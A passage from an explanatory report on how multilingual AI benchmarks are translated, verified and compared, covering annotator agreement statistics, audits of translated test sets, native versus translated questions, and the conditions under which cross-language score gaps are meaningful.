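| Professional translation from MMMLU | Bengali, Chinese, German, Indonesian, Italian, Japanese, Korean, Portuguese, Swahili, Yoruba |
| Machine translation, partly edited by paid professionals | Arabic, French, Hindi, Spanish |
| Machine translation, partly edited by volunteers and other community members | Amharic, Czech, Malay, Persian, Romanian, Russian, Sinhala, Telugu, Turkish, Ukrainian, Vietnamese |
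| Machine translation only | 16 others, including Greek, Malagasy and Shona |

The paid professionals edited an average of 789 items per language (5.6% of MMLU's 14,042), and the community members edited 362 (2.6%). Both shares are well below the 20% of corrected text that Yukhymenko and colleagues estimated. Reviewers checked more items than they edited, because they accepted some translations unchanged, but they fully reviewed only 37% of the items they were given. A language needed only 50 human-translated items to count as community-translated. Scores in Czech are therefore based mostly on Google's machine translations, while scores in Yoruba are based on a professional translation.

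Annotators reported their own proficiency, and the main requirement for the paid group was native or professional command of the language. Singh and colleagues did not formally ask this group about their backgrounds, which they say they don't believe affected the data. Nobody can test that belief for languages as varied as Arabic and Spanish without a record of where the annotators came from. Researchers who want only human-translated or post-edited items can use Global-MMLU Lite, which has 400 items in each of 15 languages, including English.

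### Three post-editors, 261 experts or one acquaintance

Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) put more people on each item in *BenchMAX*, a benchmark that covers English and 16 other languages, with tasks such as maths, programming and following instructions. Three native speakers separately corrected each machine translation, except in the long-document test, which nobody post-edited. Automatic checks, including one by a language model, sent weak versions back for at least three rounds of work. All 16 languages went through the same process, which makes large differences in translation quality less likely than in Global-MMLU.

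A fourth person was supposed to choose the best of the three versions, but often favoured the first one shown. Huang and colleagues suggest that the versions were too similar to tell apart. Correcting for this bias would have meant showing people the versions in all six possible orders, which was too expensive. Instead, GPT-4o mini made the final choice by comparing two versions at a time, in both orders.

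BenchMAX required annotators of its science questions to have at least a bachelor's degree. That is a weak guarantee of expertise, because the questions come from GPQA, a set of biology, physics and chemistry questions on which human experts score below 70%. The annotators' work still seems to have helped. Meta's Llama 3.1 70B averaged 33.7% on plain Google translations of the questions and 35.8% on BenchMAX's versions, while Alibaba's Qwen2.5 72B rose from 36.9% to 39.4%.

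OpenAI's *Introducing IndQA* (2025) describes a test for which 261 subject experts wrote the questions themselves, 2,278 in total, about Indian culture in 12 languages, including Hinglish, a mixture of Hindi and English. The experts included a Punjabi composer, an editor of Kannada dictionaries and an architecture professor who studies the temples of Odisha. They also wrote an English translation, an ideal answer and grading criteria for each question, and other experts reviewed the work until it was ready for approval.

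IndQA has the best expertise of these projects, but it averages only about two experts and 19 questions for each of its 120 combinations of language and subject (12 languages and 10 subject areas). One person's region or interests can therefore shape the questions for a whole combination. The questions also differ between languages, and OpenAI warns against using the scores to compare languages.

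Smaller studies often have one reviewer per language. *Beyond "To whom it may concern"* (2026) used personal contacts to find one native speaker each of French, Indonesian, Ukrainian, Khmer and Javanese. Each person rated 160 translations. As with PISA-BENCH's single readers, one person's strictness could explain a low rating. A second reader in each language would help to check this and make it possible to measure agreement.

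### Why agreement statistics can conflict

*Gold vs. Translation*, an October 2026 study by Thellmann, Stadler and colleagues, shows that a single agreement figure can be misleading. To compare translated tests with locally written ones, they needed to know which questions were culturally sensitive. They took 100 locally written items in each of five languages and had three professionals label each one. They recruited these annotators through ProZ.com, an online marketplace for translators.

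| Language | All three agreed | Fleiss' kappa | Gwet's AC1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estonian | 91% | 0.83 | 0.91 |
| Danish | 84% | 0.25 | 0.88 |
| Swedish | 83% | 0.77 | 0.78 |
| Lithuanian | 80% | 0.72 | 0.75 |
| Norwegian | 65% | 0.44 | 0.60 |

The Danish and Swedish annotators were unanimous about equally often, but kappa is three times as high in Swedish. Both statistics use the kappa formula from the section on scoring, with *P* now measuring how often two annotators agree. They differ in how they estimate *P*ₑ, the agreement expected by chance.

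In Danish, all three annotators agreed on 84 items. On each of the other 16, two outvoted the third, so only one of the three possible pairs agreed. That gives *P* = 0.84 + 0.16/3 = 0.893. Of the 300 ratings, 277 were "sensitive", a share of 0.923. Kappa assumes that annotators guessing at random would use each label in these proportions, so

*P*ₑ = 0.923² + 0.077² = 0.858

κ = (0.893 − 0.858) / (1 − 0.858) = 0.25.

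AC1 treats such a lopsided split as a sign that annotators seldom had to guess. With two labels, its estimate is

*P*ₑ = 2 × 0.923 × 0.077 = 0.142

AC1 = (0.893 − 0.142) / (1 − 0.142) = 0.88.

Both numbers are correct, but they measure different things. The published totals imply that 82 items got three votes for "sensitive", 15 got two, one got one and two got none. When one Danish annotator called an item "not sensitive", another annotator of the same item agreed only 30% of the time. The labels are therefore good evidence that nearly all of these Danish questions are sensitive, as AC1 suggests, but poor evidence about which few are not, as kappa suggests. Kappa is also imprecise because there are so few exceptions, and its 95% confidence interval runs from −0.05 to 0.51.

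In Norwegian, both statistics are fairly low, so the annotators did disagree more. The reason could be the annotators themselves or the questions, since the Norwegian items came from a broadcaster's quizzes and the Estonian ones from exams. Agreement also fell when annotators had to classify the knowledge an item required as cultural, regional, dialect or none. The three Lithuanian annotators all agreed on only 36 of 100 items, and on 13 they gave three different answers.

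Thellmann and colleagues calculated all these figures from the labels annotators chose before GPT-5.2 helped them review their work. If they had used the revised labels, the model's suggestions could have raised agreement by leading annotators towards the same answer.

Krippendorff's alpha is another common statistic. It equals 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance, and it can handle different numbers of ratings per item. Singh and colleagues used it for their cultural labels, which came from 3 to 10 people per question, and found the most disagreement in MMLU's moral scenarios. But every moral scenario in their sample received a label for cultural, regional or dialect knowledge, and alpha, like kappa, can be low when nearly all the labels are the same. The statistic itself may therefore account for some of the apparent disagreement.

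By convention, a Krippendorff's alpha below 0.667 is too low even for tentative conclusions. *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* reports that agreement on translation quality is well below this threshold, particularly in languages with little training text. It recommends clearer guidelines, better training and less tiring sessions, and suggests using language models to flag inconsistent human annotations.

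### How many errors several reviewers miss

High agreement doesn't show that annotators are right, because they may all miss the same error. Suppose each reviewer catches 60% of translation errors, so one reviewer misses 40%. If three reviewers work independently and the builder makes every correction any of them suggests, 0.4³, or 6.4%, of the errors remain.

Real reviewers share blind spots. Suppose that 20% of errors are invisible to all of them, such as wrong technical terms that sound natural, and that each reviewer catches 75% of the rest. Each still catches 60% overall (0.8 × 0.75), but three now leave

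0.2 + 0.8 × 0.25³ = 0.21,

or 21% of the errors, more than three times as many as before. A fourth reviewer of the same kind would reduce this only to 20%. If the fourth were a subject expert who also caught 60% of the hidden errors, 8% would remain. Once a few people have read an item, adding someone with different knowledge therefore helps more than adding another similar reader. A verifier who starts from the English can also catch errors that people correcting the same machine draft have all accepted.

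The calculation assumes that the builder combines everyone's corrections, but BenchMAX chose one of three complete versions. If an item has two errors and each editor independently has a 60% chance of fixing each one, always choosing the best version leaves 13% of errors on average, and choosing at random leaves 40%.

### What a clean audit of 25 items shows

Builders often check a small random sample at the end. Suppose a reviewer reads 25 items in one language and finds no errors. If a share *p* of all the items were faulty, the chance of this result would be (1 − *p*)²⁵, which falls to 5% when *p* is 11.3%. The check therefore rules out only error rates above about 11% at 95% confidence. A test the size of MMLU could still have nearly 1,600 faulty items.

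That result also assumes that the reviewer never misses an error. If the reviewer catches only 60% of errors, the limit rises to about 19% (11.3% / 0.6). Even with a perfect reviewer, ruling out an error rate above 1% requires about 300 items with no errors, and each language needs its own sample.

### The Icelandic audit

*Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?* (March 2026) audits 12 Icelandic benchmarks. Three of its authors, all with a background in Icelandic linguistics, labelled a random tenth of each benchmark, up to 250 items. They rated each item valid, flawed or severely flawed. The table shows six of the results.

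| Benchmark | How it was made | Items sampled | Result | Alpha |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WinoGrande | Human translation | 109 | None severely flawed | 0.54 |
| ARC, version used by the company Miðeind | Machine translation | 112 | 55% valid | 0.61 |
| ARC, version used by the EuroEval leaderboard | Machine translation | 112 | 20% valid | 0.39 |
| MultiWikiQA | Questions written by a language model | 250 | Under half valid | 0.71 |
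| MMLU | Machine translation | 28 | Under 10% valid | 0.31 |
| HellaSwag | Machine translation | 250 | None valid | 0.22 |

HellaSwag's low alpha doesn't cast doubt on the main finding, because the annotators disagreed only about whether its items were flawed or severely flawed. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet produced both versions of ARC, so quality doesn't depend on the model alone.

The MultiWikiQA result shows why verifiers need a clear task. In an earlier check, crowd workers gave 150 Icelandic items an average fluency rating of 2.68 out of 3, but fluency ratings don't measure whether a question makes sense. One question asks for the parents of a man named Sigurjón Nordal, but the article never mentions him. It is about the philosopher Salvör Nordal, and the answer key gives her parents.

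The most surprising result was for Belebele, the reading test. Its creators say that fluent experts made it without machine translation, but the auditors found relatively few valid items in the Icelandic version. In one item, where all the options are countries or other political territories, the correct answer, Turkey, is translated as *kalkúnn*, the bird. The auditors argue that nobody fluent in both languages would make this mistake, and suspect that the hired translators used machine translation for at least some of the work.

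The suspicion of machine translation is reasonable, because translation programs often make this kind of mistake when they translate a word without its context. But one clear example and a low overall rating don't prove it, and a careless human translator working through a list of single words might make the same mistake. Comparing the Icelandic text with the output of popular translation services, as MGSM's agency did, would be a stronger test. If the auditors are right, studies that use Belebele as their example of human translation may partly be comparing one machine translation with another.

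The audit's annotators knew that some of the benchmarks were machine-translated, which may have made them stricter. Their labels also don't distinguish clumsy language from wrong answers, so the share of flawed items can't serve as *d* in the defective-item formula.

### Pay and scarcity

Pay affects who is available and how carefully they can work. Translators paid a low rate per word have a reason to paste the text into a translation program. *Beyond Prompts* (2026) reports paying annotators the standard commercial translation rates in their region, with experts earning about twice as much an hour as the people who assessed translations. *Native Design Bias* paid at least €12.11 an hour. Other projects rely on unpaid volunteers, such as the native speakers who rated translations for *Do Language Models Reason Across Languages?* (2026).

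If an expert costs twice as much as an ordinary reviewer, one of each costs the same as three ordinary reviewers. In the earlier example with hidden errors, the expert and ordinary reviewer together would miss 13% of errors, while the three ordinary reviewers would miss 21%. Ordinary reviewers would still be the better choice for everyday questions, which need little specialist knowledge.

In small languages, a builder may not find three qualified people, whatever the pay. *Rethinking Annotation* (2022) points out that reaching native speakers can mean travelling to remote places and working with older people who have little experience with technology. It tested language learners as annotators and found that their labels were nearly as accurate as native speakers' on easier tasks. Combining several learners' labels almost closed the remaining gap. But learners took 13 to 15 minutes per session,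 compared with 8 for native speakers, and were paid more than twice as much per hour, so they weren't a cheap alternative. They are also better suited to labelling than to judging whether a translation sounds natural.

When only one verifier is available, the builder can repeat some earlier items in later batches to see whether the verifier gives the same answers. This measures consistency but doesn't detect errors the verifier misses every time. A subject teacher who speaks the language but reads no English may be easier to recruit than a second translator, and would catch different errors.

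### What to disclose

Papers tend to report basic facts about annotation but leave out the guidelines and training. Kunilovskaya and colleagues found that recruitment was reported for 90.4% of tasks and the number of items for 86.0%, but guidelines for only 34.1% and training details for 18.7%. These percentages are approximate because they used a language model to extract the information. Researchers may also have taken steps that they didn't report.

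They recommend reporting how the researchers recruited annotators, how many there were, how many saw each item, and their training, language proficiency, expertise and pay, along with the guidelines and quality checks. For a multilingual benchmark, each language needs its own entry. A useful one for Telugu might read:

*1,000 items, machine-translated. Two post-editors and one verifier, all living in Telangana, read 600 of them, and nobody read the other 400. A physics teacher solved the 80 physics items without the key. Post-editors could use dictionaries but not translation programs. Pay was by the hour.*

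This entry shows that the 400 unread items need separate scores and that no one from Andhra Pradesh, the other main Telugu-speaking state, took part. The builder can make separate scoring possible by marking each item with the checks it received. Publishing the original ratings is more useful than publishing any single agreement statistic, because others can then calculate kappa, AC1 or alpha.

Kunilovskaya and colleagues warn against collecting sensitive personal data without a good reason. In a language with few annotators, a person's age, profession and home town may identify them, so a benchmark builder may have to publish only the region.

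## Translating questions or writing new ones

A benchmark with no translation errors can still test the wrong thing. MMLU's law questions are about US law in every language. The Romanian version tests whether a model can use its English-language knowledge in Romanian, but a high score is little evidence that the model could help people in Romania with Romanian law.

### Translation, adaptation and native writing

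Benchmark builders who want more locally relevant questions can adapt existing ones or replace them. Adaptation keeps the kind of problem but changes details such as units, places and institutions to suit the reader's country. To replace the questions with a native test, speakers of the language write new ones or collect them from local exams, so there is no English original.

GAIA is an English benchmark for AI agents, which are models that complete tasks in several steps with tools such as web search. One of its tasks involves returning bottles for money on a road trip in the United States. A builder could give Korean readers three things in its place:

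| Method | The Korean item | What it shares with the English item |
|---|---|---|
| Translation | The same American trip, described in Korean | Facts, steps and answer |
| Adaptation | A trip on Korean roads, in metric units, with Korea's reward for recycling | Kind of problem and, ideally, difficulty |
| Native writing | A new task that a Korean writer chose | At most, the skill it tests |

Each step towards local relevance leaves the versions with less in common. If an agent solves the American trip in English and fails it in Korean, the likely causes are the language, a translation error or chance. If the question was also adapted to Korea, the agent may also have failed because information about Korean recycling rewards is harder to find online. If Korean speakers wrote their own questions, a low Korean average may only mean that they chose harder topics.

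### Cultural sensitivity and model rankings

Singh and colleagues labelled 28% of their MMLU sample culturally sensitive and recorded which cultures the questions were about. Western culture accounted for 86.5% of the culture tags, and 73.9% of the questions on Western culture needed knowledge of the United States. They labelled 68% of humanities questions sensitive, but only 3% of questions in science, technology, engineering and maths (30 of 950).

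To test whether this affects comparisons between models, Singh and colleagues ranked 14 models in each language on all the labelled questions. They then ranked them twice more, once using only the sensitive questions and once using only the culturally agnostic ones, which need no such knowledge. The table shows how much the new rankings differed from the original ones, averaged over languages.

| Questions | Models that changed rank | Places moved, all models together |
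|---|---|---|
| Culturally agnostic | 3.4 | 3.7 |
| Culturally sensitive | 5.7 | 7.3 |

The last column adds up the movements of all 14 models, so the average model moved only about half a place on the sensitive questions. Some models moved further, such as Alibaba's Qwen2.5 7B, which fell three places in Chinese, French, German, Hindi and Spanish.

The ranking would probably have changed more on the sensitive questions than on the agnostic ones even if culture had no effect. The agnostic questions make up 72% of the full set, so a ranking based on them can't differ much from the overall one. There are only about 800 sensitive questions, so chance affects their ranking more. Science, technology, engineering and maths also make up a third of the labelled questions but only 2.9% of the sensitive ones, so a model that is mainly good at maths would rank lower on the sensitive questions regardless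 of what it knew about the United States.

Global-MMLU Lite gives somewhat better evidence, because it has 200 questions of each kind in every language. Seven models' scores varied more between languages on the sensitive questions (an average standard deviation of 10.4 percentage points) than on the agnostic ones (7.7). Cultural content therefore seems to affect comparisons between languages, although some of the extra variation could come from translation, since phrases like "Mom & Pop" are hard to translate well. A better test of the effect on rankings would use equal numbers of sensitive and agnostic questions from the same subjects.

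Singh and colleagues recommend reporting a separate score for each kind of question. This takes little extra work and shows how much a model's score depends on the largely American material. It can't measure how well the model knows any other country, because Global-MMLU adds no questions about other places.

### Adapting the GAIA agent benchmark

Kim, Uhlig and Wuebker (2026), in *GAIA-v2-LILT*, adapted 165 GAIA tasks for Arabic, German, Hindi, Korean and Brazilian Portuguese. They work for LILT, a translation company, which has a commercial interest in showing that machine translation alone isn't enough. They started from an existing machine translation and looked for four kinds of problem:

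1. The translation is wrong or unnatural. One German version was in Italian and contained the answer.
2. The question and the answer key no longer match. One task asks for a three-letter country code, and the translation program turned the answer, CUB for Cuba, into the Arabic for "lion cub". In a German chess task, the answer key kept the English *Rd5* for a rook move that Germans write as *Td5*.
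3. The content doesn't suit the country, as with the American bottle task.
4. The difficulty has changed. In one riddle, the English text is written backwards. The Korean draft ran forwards and left only the English clue "tfel" reversed, which made it easier to read.

Programs first checked for the wrong language, leaked answers and missing numbers or links. Language models then evaluated wording, meaning, cultural fit and the match between question and answer, each in a separate step. Finally, a linguist reviewed each task, and a second linguist and a machine learning researcher checked the result. The reviewers changed 81% of the German tasks, all of the Hindi ones and 85% to 92% of those in the other languages.

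Kim and colleagues tested GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 on both versions. The three models averaged 73.3% in English.

| Language | Machine translation | Reviewed version | Remaining gap to English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 32.9% | 49.5% | 23.8 points |
| German | 48.9% | 65.7% | 7.7 points |
| Hindi | 34.2% | 62.0% | 11.3 points |
| Korean | 33.7% | 62.0% | 11.3 points |
| Portuguese | 48.3% | 62.2% | 11.1 points |

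The reviewers corrected errors and adapted content at the same time, so the gains don't show what adaptation alone contributed. Kim and colleagues found that after the review, Gemini's result changed, in either direction, on 67.9% of tasks with a mismatch between question and answer, about half of those with a cultural problem and 40.6% of those with unnatural wording. Many tasks had several problems. Agents can also succeed on one attempt and fail on the next, so the figure for cultural problems is hard to interpret without the rate of change for unedited tasks.

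The best argument for adaptation is that an agent given an American task in Korean may translate it into English and solve the original. Its score would then be weak evidence of how well it would handle a Korean user's own errands. The main objection is that adaptation may change how hard a task is. Kim and colleagues asked reviewers to check this by working through the tasks, for example by searching the web in the local language, but the study didn't measure difficulty. The remaining 11.3-point Korean gap is therefore between scores on English tasks and scores on Korean tasks that are partly different. Translating the adapted Korean tasks into English would help, because models could then attempt both sets of tasks in both languages.

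The adaptation was also incomplete. Images, audio files and PDFs stayed in English, and tasks kept their American setting where no local equivalent existed.

### The case for identical items

Researchers who build parallel benchmarks accept content that is foreign to some speakers so that they can use the same questions in every language. Harder topics then can't explain a gap between a model's scores in two languages. Researchers can also examine each question that a model answers correctly in English but not in another language, and look for the reason.

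*OmnilingualGAIA2* (Caciolai, Huguet Cabot and colleagues, 2026) used a model to translate GAIA2, a later benchmark in which agents work in simulated phone apps such as email and a calendar. The model translated the tasks and the contents of the apps into ten languages, without adapting them. A shared list of terms kept names consistent, so that a contact mentioned in a task had the same spelling in the address book.

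Seven agents, each given three attempts per task, had success rates 8.8 to 18.4 points lower in the other languages than in English. Caciolai and colleagues attribute 55% of the gap to the agents, 35% to faulty translation and 10% to the scorer. They conclude that the gap comes mainly from the agents, but by their own count faulty translation and the scorer account for nearly half of it.

The division is also less clear than the percentages suggest. Chinese, Japanese and Indonesian nouns often don't show whether they are singular or plural, and agents working in these languages sometimes did more than the user wanted. Caciolai and colleagues count these cases as agent failures, but the English instruction contained a cue that the translation lacked, so the agents did not receive quite the same task.

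A more basic objection is that the same questions may represent some languages much better than others. Hupkes and Bogoychev (2025), in *MultiLoKo*, measured how much this matters. Native speakers of 31 languages wrote 500 questions per language about popular Wikipedia pages in their own language, leaving out topics that are famous everywhere. Translators then translated the English questions into the other 30 languages and the other questions into English. A model's Swedish, for example, could therefore be tested both on questions written in Swedish and on questions translated from English.

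The 11 models had the same ranking on both kinds of question, which supports the use of parallel tests. Scores in individual languages were much less consistent. GPT-4o's score on local questions differed from its score on translated ones by up to 22 points, and with 250 questions in each set, chance could explain a difference of only about 10. For Gemini 2.0 Flash, the correlation between the languages' difficulty rankings on the two sets was just 0.54. A developer who used translated questions to decide which languages needed more work could choose the wrong ones.

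### The case for native questions

Tests written by native speakers can include questions that can't be translated. For *MultiNRC*, Fabbri, Mares and colleagues (2025) collected 1,055 reasoning questions from native speakers of French, Spanish and Chinese. One French riddle asks for a noun that is masculine in the singular and feminine in the plural (*délice*, "delight"), which doesn't work in English because English nouns have no grammatical gender. The team translated the questions on culture and maths into English but had to leave out those on grammar and wordplay, which make up 45% of the test. Other teams collect existing questions, as Romanou, Foroutan and colleagues (2024) did with local exams for *INCLUDE*, a test of regional knowledge.

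Native questions can also show strengths that translated ones don't. In MultiLoKo, Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 6.1 points higher on average when local questions were asked in the local language than in English, the reverse of the usual language gap. Some chat models lost points in English because they didn't give the bare answer the scorer required. But base models followed the format well, and the base version of Llama 3.1 405B showed a similar difference of 6.4 points.

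On MultiNRC, whether models scored higher when the questions were in English varied by subject and language. The table shows how much higher 14 models scored, on average, in English.

| Original language | Culture | Maths |
|---|---|---|
| French | −5.0 points | +1.0 |
| Spanish | +3.5 | +19.1 |
| Chinese | +1.4 | +12.5 |

The maths questions depend on local facts, such as the size of an old Spanish unit of length, and Fabbri and colleagues suggest that models recall these facts more reliably in English. The translators may also have helped by making questions clearer, since their instructions were to translate the logic instead of the literal words.

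The most cited evidence for native tests comes from *The Bitter Lesson Learned from 2,000+ Multilingual Benchmarks* by Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025). They ranked 30 models on several tests and compared each ranking with the one from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two responses. They measured agreement with Spearman's correlation, which is 1 if two rankings are identical and 0 if they are unrelated. The Chinese results included one native test, CMMLU, which consists of questions from Chinese exams.

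| Test in Chinese | Origin | Correlation with users' ranking |
|---|---|---|
| MGSM | Translated | 0.86 |
| ARC | Translated | 0.82 |
| CMMLU | Native | 0.68 |
| Global-MMLU | Translated | 0.49 |
| MMLU | Translated | 0.47 |

Wu and colleagues conclude that local tests capture something that translation loses, because CMMLU scores correlate better with users' judgments than scores on either translation of MMLU. The evidence is suggestive, but it comes from one native test in one language. With 30 models, the 95% confidence interval for the correlation is roughly 0.4 to 0.84 for CMMLU and 0.1 to 0.7 for translated MMLU. Both correlations use the same models, so the difference between them may be more certain than these ranges imply.

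In the same table, scores on two translated tests, of school maths and science, match users' judgements more closely than scores on the native test do. This is the strongest evidence against the conclusion. Wu and colleagues argue that reasoning depends less on language and suffers less in translation. If they are right, a test's subject may matter more than whether it is native or translated.

A second weakness of native tests is that nothing keeps their difficulty equal across languages. On MultiLoKo's local questions, models' second-highest average score was in Tagalog, ahead of languages with far more training text. Hupkes and Bogoychev suspect that the Tagalog writers asked easier questions. *Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss* (Skorobogat, Prabhu and Bethge, 2026) makes a similar objection to INCLUDE, where the German questions may come from a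 driving test and the French ones from other topics.

MultiNRC's selection rule makes comparisons between its languages even harder. Fabbri and colleagues kept a question only if at least three of five leading models got it wrong. If models are better at French than at Spanish, French writers have to find harder questions to pass this filter, which hides the models' advantage in French. The rule also biases the scores against the five models used in the filter. The top score in mid-2025 was 49%, by OpenAI's o3-pro. This score is therefore evidence that hard native questions exist, but not that o3-pro would fail half of the questions French, Spanish or Chinese speakers normally ask.

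### How well translated MMLU predicts native scores

Most languages have few native tests, so it would be useful to know when a translated test can substitute for a native one. Thellmann, Stadler and colleagues studied this in *Gold vs. Translation*, the October 2026 paper whose cultural labels the previous section examined. They tested 29 models, from under 2 billion to over 70 billion parameters, on about 2,800 MMLU questions that DeepL had translated into each of five Nordic and Baltic languages. They also ran the models on native tests in those languages, giving seven pairings of a native test with translated MMLU.

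The native tests differ widely. Skolprov contains Swedish university entrance questions and licensing exams for doctors, dentists and other health professions, and Exam-ET comes from Estonian school exams. NRK-Quiz consists of quizzes by Norway's public broadcaster, and DanishCitizenTest comes from the exams for Danish citizenship and permanent residence. SwedishFacts asks about people and events in Sweden and is the only test without answer options. The other two come from INCLUDE.

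Thellmann and colleagues first checked whether each pair of tests ranked the models alike. They used Kendall's τ, which, if there are no ties, is

τ = (pairs of models in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs.

A τ of 1 means identical rankings. The 29 models form 406 pairs, so a τ of 0.89 means that the two tests rank roughly 22 pairs in opposite orders, and a τ of 0.51 means that they do so for roughly 100.

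| Native test | Questions | Rank agreement (τ) | Top-five models in common | Added predictive value | Evidence for it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skolprov (Swedish) | 545 | 0.89 | 5 | 0.128 | Robust |
| Exam-ET (Estonian) | 1,614 | 0.88 | 5 | 0.024 | Robust |
| INCLUDE (Lithuanian) | 534 | 0.87 | 5 | 0.076 | Robust |
| NRK-Quiz (Norwegian) | 3,600 | 0.85 | 4 | 0.041 | Robust |
| DanishCitizenTest | 668 | 0.82 | 3 | 0.009 | Marginal |
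| INCLUDE (Estonian) | 224 | 0.72 | 3 | 0.059 | Marginal |
| SwedishFacts | 1,292 | 0.51 | 3 | 0.035 | None |

High agreement on its own proves little, because a 70-billion-parameter model will beat a 1-billion-parameter model on almost any test. Thellmann and colleagues therefore asked whether the translated score helps to predict the native score once a model's size and general command of the language are known. They fitted two regressions for each pairing:

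1. native score = *a* + *b*₁*s* + *b*₂*B*
2. native score = *a* + *b*₁*s* + *b*₂*B* + *b*₃*x*

Here *s* is the logarithm of the number of parameters, *B* is the model's score on the reading test Belebele in the same language, and *x* is its score on translated MMLU. The added predictive value is the increase in *R*², the share of the variation in native scores that the regression explains.

They called the evidence robust if the improvement was statistically significant, the 95% confidence interval for *b*₃ excluded zero, and the result held after they removed any one of the 17 model families. Four pairings met all three criteria. The result for DanishCitizenTest was no longer significant without Cohere's, Meta's or Alibaba's models. The Estonian part of INCLUDE failed the third check without Alibaba's models, perhaps because it has only 224 questions.

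The added value can be misleading. Translated MMLU adds only 0.024 for Exam-ET, but model size and Belebele already explained 95.4% of the variation, so it accounted for about half of what was left. It adds more for SwedishFacts, 0.035, but this could easily be due to chance (*p* = 0.24), and the published figures imply that all three predictors together explain only about 40% of the variation in scores.

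Thellmann and colleagues think translated MMLU works best where the native test covers similar material. Skolprov and Exam-ET fit this explanation, since physics and medicine are much the same in Sweden and the United States. But translated MMLU can still be useful when the native test has local content. Annotators judged 75 of 100 sampled NRK-Quiz questions culturally sensitive, yet the pairing of NRK-Quiz with translated MMLU passed every check.

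SwedishFacts is the hardest case to interpret. Its questions are almost all about Sweden, but models also have to write an answer instead of choosing one, so either the content or the format could explain the poor match. DanishCitizenTest offers some support for the content explanation, because it has answer options and mostly local content, and translated MMLU added very little there. But NRK-Quiz is evidence against it. Retesting the same models on SwedishFacts with answer options would help to separate the two explanations. The result also changed somewhat when Thellmann and colleagues added English MMLU scores as a third control. The confidence interval for *b*₃ then excluded zero, although the improvement was still not significant (*p* = 0.09).

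The wide range of model sizes probably makes the rankings look more alike than they would for a buyer choosing between several strong models. The study also used only DeepL and five European languages. Because it compares models within each language, it doesn't show whether translated MMLU measures the gap between languages correctly.

### Round-trip translation as a test

Skorobogat and colleagues reject both the translated and the native tests now in common use. In their view, these tests mostly measure maths and factual knowledge rather than how well a model uses a language. Their evidence comes from three open models, each with and without a reasoning mode. They calculated how well these models' scores on two multilingual benchmarks matched two other rankings, one from an English test of the same skill and one from user votes on LMArena (formerly Chatbot Arena).

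| Test | Correlation with a similar English test | Correlation with users' votes |
|---|---|---|
| MT-AIME24, translated competition maths | 0.94 | −0.09 |
| INCLUDE, native exam questions | 0.83 | −0.26 |
| Round-trip translation | – | 0.94 |

They also read one Qwen model's mistakes in 11 languages. On MT-AIME24, most were errors in logic or calculation, including all of those in French, Russian and Thai. On INCLUDE, most came from missing or wrong facts. The models they examined did nearly all their reasoning in English, whatever the language of the question.

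Their alternative, Lost in Translation (LiT), uses back-translation, a check on translators, to test models. A model translates an English text through a chain of four languages, such as Japanese, Korean, Chinese and Russian, then back into English. An LLM judge compares the result with the original and marks errors under MQM, with an extra 25-point penalty for the worst ones. A text passes if it keeps at least 80 of 100 points. LiT has eight chains and 200 texts, including academic abstracts and slang.

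The method needs no human translations, and the judge only has to read English, so it doesn't need to be reliable in a language like Amharic. Models also have plenty of room to improve. On three chains of widely used languages, Gemini 3 Flash passed 97.0% of the time and Gemma 4 31B passed 89.0%. On two chains that included languages such as Hausa and Quechua, Gemini passed 59.2% of the time and Gemma passed 32.0%.

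The 0.94 correlation with users' votes is weaker evidence than it looks. It covers only six models, and the two rankings are identical except for one swapped pair of neighbours. Unrelated rankings would match that closely less than 1% of the time, so the link is probably real, but its strength is very uncertain. INCLUDE's −0.26 is also very uncertain and could easily occur by chance even if the true correlation were moderately positive. Skorobogat and colleagues measured the 0.94 on simpler round trips, through one language at a time and in seven widely used languages, so it doesn't show that the results for Hausa or Quechua match what speakers of those languages think.

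Wu and colleagues found that MGSM scores agreed closely with users' votes, whereas Skorobogat and colleagues found a near-zero correlation for translated maths. The choice of models may explain the difference. Wu and colleagues' 30 models varied much more in overall strength, and stronger models tend to do better at everything, while Skorobogat and colleagues deliberately compared models of similar strength. Testing a larger set of similar models would show which result holds more generally.

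A more serious objection is that LiT shares the main weakness of back-translation, since stiff or overly formal Korean can still be translated back into perfect English. Skorobogat and colleagues tried to address this with 60 extra texts full of idioms, ambiguous words and changes of register, and found that the models ranked much as before. But they scored these texts in the same way, so this check can miss the same problems. Native speakers would have to read the intermediate translations to catch them. LiT also can't detect missing local knowledge, because the model never has to answer a question.

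*Translation as a Scalable Proxy for Multilingual Evaluation* (2026) takes a different approach to the same idea, comparing translation quality with scores on nine existing benchmarks, including MGSM and Belebele. If Skorobogat and colleagues are right about such benchmarks, agreement with those scores would be little reason to trust a translation test.

Their criticism applies most strongly when someone treats a score in one language as a measure of ability in that language. A model that scores 40% on hard maths problems in Thai may understand Thai well but be weak at maths. If it also scores 40% on the same problems in English, subtracting one score from the other removes the effect of that weakness and leaves a language gap of zero. This comparison requires the same questions in both languages, so a native test needs English versions of its questions, like those in MultiLoKo.

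## When scores in two languages can be compared

A score gap between two languages shows that the model is less able in the lower-scoring one only if several premises are true. Many readers will draw that conclusion from a results table, but each kind of fault described in the previous sections makes one of the premises false.

### The premises behind the conclusion

When a model scores lower in language L than in English on the same items, the most likely explanation is that it is less able in L, provided six conditions hold. The items must mean the same in both languages, the answer keys must be correct in both, the scorer must be equally accurate in both, the register must be comparable, the content must be equally relevant to speakers of both, and the difference must be larger than chance would produce. Researchers can check each condition separately.

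| Premise | Check | Result that defeats it |
|---|---|---|
| Same meaning | People who read both languages well compare a random sample of items | Many translations change the meaning |
| Correct keys | A subject expert solves the items in each language without seeing the key | The expert rejects more keys in L than in English |
| Even-handed scorer | Speakers of each language label a sample of responses without seeing the scorer's verdicts | The scorer rejects more correct answers in L, or accepts more wrong ones in English |
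| Comparable register | The model answers the same items in another register that speakers also use | The gap shrinks or disappears |
| Equally relevant content | The researcher scores culturally sensitive items separately | The gap comes mainly from items about another country |
| More than chance | The researcher runs a paired test on the items | A model equally able in both languages would often show a gap this large |

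A failed check removes support for the conclusion, but the conclusion may still be true. After Peter and colleagues corrected MGSM, most of GPT-5's French gap disappeared, but GPT OSS 20B still scored 18 points lower in Swahili than in English.

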